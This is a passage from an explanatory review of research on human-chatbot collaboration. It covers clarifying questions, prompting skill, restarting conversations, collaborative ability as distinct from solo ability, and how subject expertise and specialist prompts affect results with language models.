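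Shaikh and colleagues found similar behaviour with requests from real chats. They built a test of 1,740 opening messages, some of which were too vague to answer well, such as "I need to remove a heart". Models asked an appropriate question in only 2.2% of the cases that called for one, but refrained from asking in 96% of the cases that didn't. These models are also old, so current rates may be quite different.

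More questions aren't always better. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score a whole conversation by whether the model ends up with the right interpretation and what it spent getting there:

reward = correct interpretation (1 or 0) − cost of the model's words − penalties for unhelpful questions

Suppose the café lawyer is equally likely to represent the landlord or the tenant, and each question deducts 0.05 from the model's score. Ignoring any deduction for the answer itself, guessing scores 0.5 on average, while asking scores 0.95 if she replies clearly, so the model should ask. If a letter accompanying the lease made it 98% likely that she represents the tenant, guessing would score 0.98 on average and asking would not be worthwhile. Ta and colleagues call the shortfall from a strong reference strategy "regret", so a model that guesses in the first case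 has a regret of 0.45. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they reached the right interpretation and whether they stopped asking at the right time.

This reward treats all wrong interpretations as equally bad. In law or medicine, where a wrong guess can do serious harm, a model should ask for clarification even when it is fairly confident. The formula also penalizes the model's words but not the use of the expert's time, which usually costs more.

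Telling a model that it may ask questions has done little. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions warning that the user might not provide everything at once and inviting it to ask for clarification. Its average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Shaikh and colleagues had more success by training a small model to predict from a user's message whether trouble would follow, and telling the chatbot to ask a question only when the small model predicted trouble. This raised the score on their test to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for ordinary models. But they had used the same kind of predictor to choose the test messages, which probably made the method look better than it would elsewhere.

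Developers can also train models to ask questions. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues had a model question simulated users with hidden preferences, then trained it on the questions that made a good final answer more likely. Models can also be trained to handle information that arrives gradually, whether or not they ask for it. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained models to respond to a request spread over several turns as they would if they had received it all at once. Small open models trained this way recovered to 92–100% of their single-message performance. The method required no stronger model as a teacher, but it doesn't help when the user never supplies the missing fact.

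### Teaching people to converse with models

Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, recruited 107 people who had used ChatGPT at most twice. Each participant had three conversations in which they tried to get ChatGPT to teach them about the dangers of social media. They then studied one of three sets of prompting guidelines and had three more conversations, for a total of 642 across all participants.

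The researchers wrote one set of guidelines themselves. It advised people to define both sides' roles, lay out the steps of the conversation, write short sentences, list subtopics and specify what the chatbot should do. Another set taught people to give the chatbot a persona and have it ask the questions, two techniques from earlier research. ChatGPT wrote the third set, which recommended using an engaging tone, being clear, taking one step at a time and interacting often.

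After the training, people more often wrote successful prompts and achieved the teaching goal in their conversations. They gave more directions and fewer answers and opinions. The study was meant to categorise common prompting errors, but its results are mostly counts of these message types and of features in people's prompts, so it doesn't rank mistakes to avoid.

The three sets of guidelines produced no significant difference in improvement, but the groups had only 20, 57 and 30 people, too few to rule out modest differences. Practice alone might explain the improvement, because everyone had already attempted the same task three times and no group practised without guidelines. The scores are also noisy, since GPT-4o did most of the labelling and matched the experts' labels only 73% of the time on average.

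A smaller classroom experiment did include an untrained group. Tymbay (2026), in *Effectiveness of Brief Prompting Instruction in AI-Assisted Communicative Practice*, randomly divided 24 Czech students of English into two groups and gave one a 90-minute lesson that turned three of Grice's maxims into prompting strategies. Students learned to supply enough context and control how relevant the output was (quantity), check facts and correct mistakes (quality), and specify the format they wanted (manner). A week later, both groups did the same 20 tasks with ChatGPT.

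The lesson made no real difference on simple tasks. On the hardest ones, trained students needed 4.2 turns on average and untrained students needed eight. The trained students also had fewer misunderstandings per task (1.5 against 3.8) and completed more tasks (87.5% against 79%). However, they were no more satisfied than the untrained students. Several untrained students worked out similar strategies during the session.

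Fewer turns don't necessarily mean better results, and Tymbay did not assess the quality of ChatGPT's output. One pair of transcripts shows how hard it is to separate prompting skill from knowing what one wants. Two students had to find a thesis supervisor. The trained student began by naming her field, asking for three suitable lecturers and specifying a format, and she got a draft email in two turns. The untrained student took six turns. ChatGPT asked her early on whether she had a topic in mind, but this clarifying question didn't help because she didn't know.

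### Correct the answer or start again?

The lawyer whose model explained the break clause from the landlord's side could reply, "This isn't really what my client needs. Can you make it more useful?" This signals that something is wrong but hardly narrows down what. The model might shorten the explanation, add headings or use simpler language, and still advise the wrong side. A colleague would probably ask what the client needs.

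A specific correction is probably enough to resolve a single misunderstanding. The expert identifies the mistake, supplies the missing fact and says what to change: "My client is the tenant, and she wants to leave as soon as the lease allows. Replace the section on the landlord's rights with the conditions she has to meet."

Several specific corrections in a row are riskier. In Laban and colleagues' simulations, users' later messages were almost always specific and accurate, yet performance still fell. Suppose the lawyer goes on to explain that the client has withheld a month's rent, that she isn't a lawyer, and that the explanation should be an email. The result may still contain traces of the version for the landlord. At that point, she could open a new chat, attach the lease again and write:

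> Write an email to my client, the tenant, explaining the break clause in the attached lease. She runs a café, has no legal training and wants to leave as soon as the lease allows. Explain when and how she must give notice, and list every condition she has to meet. She has withheld one month's rent in a dispute over repairs, so explain how this could affect her right to leave. Below the email, quote the lease wording for each condition so I can check it, and list anything unclear in the lease.

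Laban and colleagues tested several ways of restating information with two older models. These are the average scores on four tasks:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All the pieces in one message in a new chat | 90.9 | 84.4 |

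Restating everything in the old chat recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, while doing so in a single message in a new chat recovered nearly all of it. Starting a new chat probably helps less with newer models when the user has only added a detail or two. It makes more sense when the task has changed or when the model keeps repeating an assumption the expert has corrected.

Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking the result to a new conversation. This saves typing, but the expert should read the summary first, because the model may include its own earlier assumptions among her requirements. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, automates a similar step by condensing the chat history in the background. This is more convenient, but the expert doesn't see the summary and so can't correct it.

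The lawyer might not have been able to write the long prompt at the start. Perhaps she thought to mention the withheld rent only when a draft listed full payment as a condition of leaving. The first conversation was still useful, even if she throws away all its drafts.

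## The ability to work with a model, apart from subject skill

The lawyer who wrote the long prompt about the break clause needed to know which facts about the tenancy mattered and to realise that the model didn't have them. Another lawyer who knew property law just as well might have left half of them out. If noticing what a model lacks is a separate ability, choosing experts only for their subject knowledge will miss some of the people who would instruct models best.

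Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated how well people solve problems alone and how well the same people solve them with a chatbot. The two abilities partly overlapped. There is fairly good evidence that they differ, but weaker evidence about what makes someone good at working with a chatbot.

### Estimating two abilities

Riedl and Weidmann analysed ChatBench, a public dataset in which 667 people answered 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone, then nine more with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People earned ten cents for each correct answer. The dataset holds 11,008 answers.

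Comparing raw percentages would be unfair, because some people drew harder questions than others. Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of success, and higher values mean a better chance. In simplified form, the equations are:

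log-odds of a correct answer alone = solo ability − difficulty of the question alone

log-odds of a correct answer with the chatbot = collaborative ability − difficulty of the question with the chatbot

Collaborative ability here means everything that helps a person do well with a chatbot, including knowledge of the subject. The interesting part is the ability that isn't predicted by how well the person does alone.

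Someone who gets all three answers right might be excellent or lucky, so the method pulls each person's estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when there is less data. The estimates still can't rank individuals reliably, and Riedl and Weidmann rely on patterns across the whole group rather than making claims about particular people. To check that the method needed to include two abilities, they also fitted a version with only one. The version with two predicted held-out answers better, by about five times the standard error of the difference.

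The correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts, so solo ability predicted only about 12% of the variation in collaborative ability.

The true correlation between solo ability and ability with a model may well be higher than 0.34. Some participants answered six questions alone, which gives a more precise estimate of their solo ability, and among them the correlation was 0.64, or 41% of the variation. At the top of the interval, 0.79, it would be 62%, so Riedl and Weidmann give 38% as a cautious minimum for the part that solo ability leaves unexplained. Estimates of solo ability from two separate sets of three questions correlated at 0.82, and the intervals around 0.64 and 0.82 overlap. The version with two abilities still predicted answers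 better in this smaller group, so the two abilities are probably distinct, but people who are good at the problems themselves have a larger advantage than a correlation of 0.34 would give them.

### What solo ability is worth with a chatbot

Riedl and Weidmann also estimated how much solo ability helps once a chatbot is available. They set the scale so that one extra unit of solo ability adds 1.00 to the log-odds of success when a person works alone. With a chatbot, the same unit added only 0.46. For someone who starts with a 50% chance, the calculation is:

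alone: e^1.00 / (1 + e^1.00) ≈ 73%

with a chatbot: e^0.46 / (1 + e^0.46) ≈ 61%

The extra ability therefore raises the chance of success by 23 percentage points when people work alone and by 11 when they use a chatbot. The interval around 0.46 runs from 0.24 to 0.77, which corresponds to a chance of success with a chatbot between 56% and 68%. Solo ability almost certainly matters less with a chatbot, but "about half" is a rough estimate.

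One reason is that the chatbot supplies some of what weaker solvers lack. They gained most from it, and the variance in ability shrank by 59% when people worked with a chatbot, which is a drop of about 35% in standard deviation. Some of this narrowing also comes from the test, since a person who already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve. A legal opinion or a treatment plan has no maximum score, so strong experts might gain more on tasks like these.

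Riedl and Weidmann then isolated the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability. A person one standard deviation above average in this skill had log-odds of answering correctly that were 0.65 higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to 66%. The skill helped more on questions that the chatbot tended to get right by itself, while solo ability showed no such pattern. If this holds, better models would make the skill more valuable, but the result is tentative because allowing for such statistical interactions improved the predictions by only slightly more than one standard error.

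### Did people just copy the answers?

Working with Llama raised people's success by 16 percentage points on average, and working with GPT-4o by 24. These estimates replace the gains of 23 and 29 points that Riedl and Weidmann reported in an earlier version of the analysis.

People could have achieved some of this improvement by simply accepting the chatbot's answers. Alone, they answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 71%, so anyone who always deferred to GPT-4o would have done better. But people also improved when they used Llama, which answered only 39% correctly on its own. The 32-point gap between the two chatbots shrank to about six points when people used them.

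Some participants had to commit to an answer before they could open the chat, so we can see how they handled disagreement with the chatbot. We can measure this by adding two rates: how often people kept a correct answer when the chatbot was wrong, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the chatbot's correct one. Someone who always defers to the chatbot scores 0 + 1 = 1, and someone who flips a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The participants scored 1.47, so they could often tell which answer to trust.

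People also improved on questions that the chatbot "could not solve" alone, meaning those it got right in no more than half of its attempts. The gain was 0.80 in log-odds, compared with 1.40 on questions it could solve. For someone starting at 50%, that means reaching 69% and 80%, respectively. People who gained a lot on one kind of question tended to gain a lot on the other, with a correlation of 0.80. Blind trust would not produce this pattern, because it helps when the chatbot is right and hurts when it is wrong. But a chatbot that succeeds 40% of the time still gives people many correct answers to copy, so copying probably explains part of the gain on these questions too.

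Conversation seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people sorted reviews or answered logic questions. Some worked alone, while the others saw a fixed recommendation from an AI system and could not reply to it. Those with a recommendation did better than people working alone on questions the system got right, but worse on all 23 it got wrong. The tasks and AI systems differed from ChatBench's, so the absence of dialogue may not be the only reason for these results.

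Riedl and Weidmann estimate that using GPT-4o turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6% of tasks and a wrong answer into a right one on 29%. Most of the harm occurred on questions that GPT-4o normally gets right, so a more accurate model would not necessarily have prevented those mistakes. The problem was in how people asked or how they interpreted the reply.

### Theory of mind

In human teams, theory of mind is one of the best predictors of who makes a good teammate. People who can work out what a colleague knows waste less time on misunderstandings. Riedl and Weidmann suspected that the same skill helps people work with chatbots. It could help even if a chatbot has no mind, because the user only needs an accurate picture of what information it has and what it can do.

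GPT-4.1 read what each participant had typed to the chatbot about a question and scored it from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind; participants didn't take a psychological test. Under the scoring instructions, people got credit for describing their own level ("I'm a beginner in physics"), specifying the form of the answer, or asking whether the chatbot could be wrong. Telling the chatbot to "answer this question" without including the question counted against them, as did asking it to decide a moral question that a person can obviously judge better. People also got credit for saying hello and thank you, so the scoring used a rather broad definition of theory of mind.

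A theory-of-mind score one point higher was associated with an additional 0.65 in log-odds of success when people used the chatbot, beyond any advantage they had alone. The interval, 0.02 to 1.26, barely excludes zero, and it includes zero under some other reasonable starting assumptions. For people working alone, the estimate was 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that theory of mind predicts success with a chatbot but not alone. I would put it less strongly, because the data are also consistent with a substantial link between theory of mind and solo ability.

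The score also correlated at 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in that part, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

Riedl and Weidmann repeated the analysis with a narrower measure that left out rapport and kept only reasoning about what the chatbot knows and can do. The typical difference between people mattered about as much as before. The coefficient rose from 0.65 to 1.53, but scores varied far less between people, with a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.94. Multiplying each coefficient by its standard deviation gives about 0.6 in both cases. Because the effect remained when rapport was left out, politeness wasn't responsible for it.

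Higher scores also went with better replies from the chatbot, while solo ability had almost no relation to reply quality. The same person tended to get better replies when their prompts showed more theory of mind than usual, which a fixed trait such as long experience with chatbots can't explain. Riedl and Weidmann also accounted for how much people wrote, how far they edited the original question, and their spelling. But GPT-4.1 graded both the prompts and the replies, and may have favoured the same qualities in both.

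A more basic problem is that the scores come from the prompts. A prompt that states the user's level and the form of the answer may get a better reply whether its author thought about the chatbot's knowledge or just followed a habit. The study didn't randomly assign people to think harder about what the chatbot knew, so it can't establish that theory of mind caused the better results. If habits are enough, a checklist might train people as well as lessons in perspective-taking.

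Human raters struggled to score theory of mind at all. Riedl and Weidmann had 32 people rate a sample of 120 dialogues, with about five ratings for each. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was only 0.13. Averaging several raters helps, and a standard formula predicts by how much:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Riedl and Weidmann report a reliability of 0.83 for the averaged ratings. With r = 0.13, the formula gives that figure for an average of 32 raters, but only about 0.43 for the five ratings that a dialogue typically received. GPT-4.1's scores agreed moderately with the human averages (0.42), about as much as one could expect when the averages are this noisy. Nine sets of ratings by language models were much more consistent with one another, but models can make the same mistakes about what theory of mind looks like.

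For domain experts, the study's biggest limitation is that it did not recruit people for their expertise and measured "solo ability" with a short quiz. A cardiologist's advantage over a layperson is far larger than the differences between these participants, and much of her work is deciding which question to ask. Both chatbots are also old. The finding that working with a model is a separate ability seems more likely to carry over to professional work than any of the exact figures.

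### When the pair does worse than its better half

Riedl and Weidmann's participants did better with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did alone, which is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

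Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and adds them to a running analysis. By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and showed the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

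In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
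| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, subject knowledge is part of the ability to work with a model, which would help explain why the two abilities in ChatBench correlate. It would also mean that experts add less as models become better than them at the task, at least when the experts' role is to accept or reject a finished answer.

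In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Tasks in which people created text, images or other content had a more favourable average of 0.19, though this was not clearly different from zero. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that an expert may contribute more by supplying what the model lacks than by approving or overruling its conclusions.

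### Can people learn it?

Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study lasted one session and had no practice trials, and only ten studies told participants whether their answers were right.

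In studies with feedback, people and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two working alone, and in studies without it they scored 0.17 below. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was larger, with averages of 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust.

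This is plausible, but only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Many experts would also find such feedback hard to get. A dietitian may not learn for months, or ever, whether a chatbot's advice helped a client.

Experience with a model is also associated with better results outside the laboratory. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using a sample of a million conversations from February 2026 that also included traffic from developers' software. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points when the report compared people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 when it also accounted for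 the model, the country and the type of use.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the report, experienced users were also 8.7 points less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and 3.6 points more likely to refine the output over several turns. They may have learned this through practice, but early adopters may have been better at using the technology from the start, and those who got poor results may have left before Anthropic took its sample. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, without evidence of whether the advice worked once the user acted on it. Following the same people over time would be much more informative.

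A randomised experiment on image generation provides better evidence of learning. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts. Each person had at least ten attempts with either DALL-E 2 or the stronger DALL-E 3, and didn't know which they were using. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches and wrote prompts 24% longer than people with DALL-E 2.

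To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. The better model alone made the images 0.0084 more similar to the target on the researchers' scale. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079. The total gain was 0.0164 after rounding, so people's adjustments accounted for about half. The DALL-E 3 group's longer prompts gave no clear benefit with DALL-E 2. People had adapted through trial and error to what the stronger model could do, in under half an hour.

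The total gain was small, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and the estimate of the prompts' share is fairly uncertain (p = 0.024). The task was also unusually good for learning, because the target picture stayed on the screen and anyone could see how far off an attempt was. In an interview with MIT Sloan, co-author David Holtz described the best prompters as people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers. That is encouraging for domain experts, but an expert asking for a treatment plan has no finished version to compare the model's answer with.

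Automatic prompt rewriting did not replace this skill. In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, and 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2 disappeared. GPT-4 had no access to the target picture, and its rewrites often added details or changed the meaning. These were 2023 systems, and newer ones may rewrite prompts better, but they would still lack any information the user left out.

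It is less clear whether formal training speeds up this learning. Two trials with doctors suggest that it might, but they don't settle the question. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 American physicians, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial in Pakistan, 58 physicians first received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. Those who then used GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those who used conventional resources, according to LUMS, a university in Lahore whose researchers took part.

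The training may have helped, but every doctor in the Pakistani trial received it, so the 28-point gap measures the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained doctors. The doctors without GPT-4o also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement. To isolate the effect of the training, a trial would have to give the same model to trained and untrained doctors.

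Few studies directly compare knowledge of AI with knowledge of a subject. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared users on 20 measures and found one significant difference, in how often they identified appliances, which it attributes to AI literacy. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20), so this result is weak evidence.

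Classroom studies suggest that some parts of the skill are easier to teach than others. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a short course made school pupils better at regulating their use of a chatbot in a science task, including noticing when a suggested prompt lacked necessary information. The study assigned pupils to groups by class schedule and did not test whether the improvement lasted. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), data science students wrote clearer prompts after demonstrations and with more time, but still had trouble evaluating the model's responses. Their technical experience remained the strongest predictor of how well they did on their homework.

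## How much subject knowledge improves the results

People who know a subject tend to get more from a language model, and a working knowledge seems to bring most of the benefit. The effect of the knowledge itself is harder to isolate, because people who understand a problem usually also describe it better. Experiments that change only the content of a prompt show that specialist information can make a large difference, while telling a model to act as a specialist makes little. In trials, the benefit doctors got from using chatbots ranged from almost none to a great deal. Members of the public did no better with chatbots than with their usual sources.

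### Expertise in 400,000 programming sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent that takes a series of actions by itself after each instruction, such as reading files, editing code and running programs. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This division should suit people who understand their problem well, even if they can't program.

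Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on five levels, from novice to expert. Nobody tested the users' knowledge. Claude based the rating on how precisely the user framed directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. Because the rating applies to the task and not to the person's job, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used the language Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

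Claude also judged the outcomes, by deciding from the transcript whether the user had achieved what they set out to do. A "verified success" required firm evidence as well, such as code that passed its tests, finished work saved to the project's history, or a statement from the user that the result was right. Anthropic compared sessions that had the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else:

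| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

A session counted as running into trouble if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Among these sessions, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices were also about three times as likely to give up, which here means the session failed and produced no code.

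The gap between intermediates and experts is small on every measure. It is at most five percentage points for verified success and about one point for partial success. Part of the reason may be that Claude's ratings are imprecise. A stronger model agreed with the classifications in most sessions, which leaves room for many mistakes, and neighbouring levels are probably the easiest to confuse. If Claude often mistook experts for intermediates, the real gap would be larger than measured. Still, Claude would have to confuse the two levels very often to hide a gap as large as the one between novices and intermediates.

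A background in programming made only a small difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, but this may be because they were more likely to tell Claude when they were satisfied, which counts as evidence of success. People outside software who choose to use a programming agent are also probably more technical than their colleagues.

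### Is it knowledge or communication?

The main problem with the study is that the expertise rating depends partly on how precisely users stated their instructions. An accountant who knew every rule but typed "fix the month-end report" could be rated a novice, while someone with modest knowledge who described the problem carefully could be rated an expert. The results therefore show that people who display expertise in their messages succeed more often, but not how much of the benefit comes from what they know and how much from how they explain it.

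Asking Claude to run tests may raise a user's expertise rating, and passing those tests then counts as firm evidence of success. This overlap could explain some of the gap in verified success, but not the whole pattern, because partial success required no such evidence and novices still failed to reach it in 23% of sessions, compared with 8–9% for intermediates and above. Claude also read the whole transcript before rating the user, so a session that went badly may have made the user look less competent, partly because confused sessions give Claude more opportunities to correct people.

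Novices and experts use the tool for different things as well. Each novice prompt typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert prompt. When Anthropic accounted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up in expertise went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. There are four steps from novice to expert, so the adjusted differences are:

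actions: 1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41, or 41% more

output: 1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63, or 63% more

The unadjusted figures are 140% and more than 400%, so most of the raw difference seems to come from who the users were and what they were working on. The success rates are already adjusted in a similar way, but adjustment only removes differences that were measured. Experts may also choose problems they know an agent can handle.

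Riedl and Weidmann found that solo ability is worth only about half as much when people have a chatbot. These results would conflict with that finding only if the gap between experts and novices were wider with Claude than without it. The data can't show this, because Anthropic did not observe how the same users would have done without Claude. If experts working alone would have succeeded at 60% of these tasks and novices at 5%, for example, a gap between 33% and 15% would mean that Claude had made expertise matter much less. The expertise rating is also closer to what Riedl and Weidmann call collaborative ability, because it is based on how people worked with the model.

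### Giving the model an expert's knowledge

One way to separate the effect of knowledge from that of communication is to give the same model the same task and change only the information in the prompt. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with problems in which a model must convince a checking program that a mathematical claim is true.

For example, the model may claim that two networks have different structures. The program secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points and asks the model which one it picked. If the structures differ, a capable model can always work out the answer. If they are the same, it can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is about one in eight million (1/2²³). To pass, the model needs a good method and must apply it without breaking the rules of the exchange or running out of time.

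The researchers gave GPT-5.6-Terra 40 problems of this kind with four different prompts, three of which were meant to represent the help a particular type of user could offer:

| Prompt | What it added | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical advice, such as recording the program's messages and leaving time for the final answer | 14 |
| Student | The general kind of method to use | 9 |
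| Expert | How the problem had been constructed and a strategy for solving it | 22 |

For the network problem, the student prompt suggested looking for an invariant, a property that stays the same when the labels are shuffled. The expert prompt also specified which local structure to recover and what to calculate from it.

The general hint improved the model's choice of method. The model took the wrong basic approach on 18 problems, down from 24. But the number of problems it failed despite a broadly right approach rose from seven to 13, so it solved no more than before. Practical advice that contained no mathematics helped more than this general knowledge did.

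This seems to conflict with the small gap between intermediates and experts in Claude Code. A likely explanation is that intermediate users there know a lot about their own projects, including what the result should look like. The student prompt contained only what someone might remember from a textbook. Knowing the details of the problem may matter more than knowing the field in general.

The improvement from nine to 22 is too large to be luck, given that GPT-5.6-Terra's three baseline runs averaged 9.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The more capable GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 21.0 without help, so the expert prompt helped about as much as switching to the better model. This suggests that such advice could become less useful as models improve, at least where the newer model can find the strategy by itself.

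However, no real experts took part. The researchers wrote the prompts, and they knew how each problem was constructed because their own software had generated it. A mathematician working on an open problem rarely knows this. The experiment is good evidence that the right specialist information helps, but it probably overstates how much of it a typical specialist could provide. The researchers also didn't test the expert's strategy together with the engineer's practical advice, which might have worked better than either alone.

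Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, tested a prompt written by a subject expert, a teacher of English for science students. They based 20 test sentences on mistakes in homework by biotechnical sciences students. Fifteen contained grammatical errors. The other five were grammatical but used everyday phrases where a scientist would use a technical term, such as "fat-liking" for "lipophilic" and "heart and blood vessel diseases" for "cardiovascular diseases".

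Specialist knowledge made little difference to grammar correction. With a general request to find and correct errors, all six models in the study fixed at least 38 of the 39 mistakes. But when GPT-4o received the same request for the other five sentences, it supplied only four of 18 technical terms, compared with 17 when it received the teacher's prompt.

Šekrst and Kovačić attribute the improvement to naming the discipline, the topic and the expected style. Their prompt identified the sentence as coming from a food science course, after lessons on lycopene, the substance that makes tomatoes red. It also included an instruction to look for "informal or lay language" in place of technical terms. The general prompt covered only errors, and many people wouldn't call "heart and blood vessel diseases" an error. The experiment can't show whether the added context or the added instruction mattered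 more.

How much expertise a user needs depends on which part of the prompt improved the results. A student who has never heard the word "lipophilic" can't ask for it, but could copy a sentence asking the model to replace everyday phrases with scientific ones. If that sentence produced most of the improvement, a teacher could write it once for the whole class. If the model needed to know the exact topic, someone who understood the course would have to update the prompt for each lesson.

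The study is also very small, covering five sentences about a single topic. With the general prompt, GPT-4o scored two out of 19 in one comparison and four out of 18 in another. Some newer models needed less help. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each found 15 of 19 terms with the general prompt.

Reference material did not reliably replace the teacher's prompt, or reliably improve results when added to it. Šekrst and Kovačić had software select passages from textbooks and lectures and add them to the prompt. GPT-4o found 17 terms with or without the passages. GPT-5 rose from 17 to 18 with ten long passages, but fell to 15 with fewer or shorter ones.

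### Telling a model to act as an expert

A common shortcut is persona prompting, which means beginning a prompt with a line like "You are an experienced cardiologist." Both prompts in the language-teaching study assigned the persona of an experienced English instructor, yet GPT-4o missed most of the technical terms with the general prompt. The persona wasn't enough to make the model respond as the teacher wanted.

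*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personas on 1,140 questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a persona, with a simple instruction to be an expert in the field, and with more detailed personas that software chose from a set of 38. A different model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy, depth and clarity.

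The average score was 4.39 without a persona and 4.38 with the best method of choosing one. Depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. Answers with the detailed personas were longer and contained more warnings and technical vocabulary, so they may have scored higher for depth partly because they sounded more like a specialist's.

Answers written with a persona scored slightly higher than those without one when people wanted advice (4.40 compared with 4.38), but lower when they wanted an explanation (4.32 compared with 4.44). These differences are small, and the choice of model and the use of another model to score its answers limit what they can show about current systems. But the lack of a general improvement makes sense, because "You are a cardiologist" contains no information about the patient or what a good answer must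 include. It mostly affects the style of the answer, whereas the teacher's prompt specified what the model should look for.

### Trials with doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports an American trial from late 2023 in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' performance on medical cases. This was disappointing because one might expect doctors to get especially good results, since they know far more about medicine than the average chatbot user. They had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, which leaves room for a moderate improvement.

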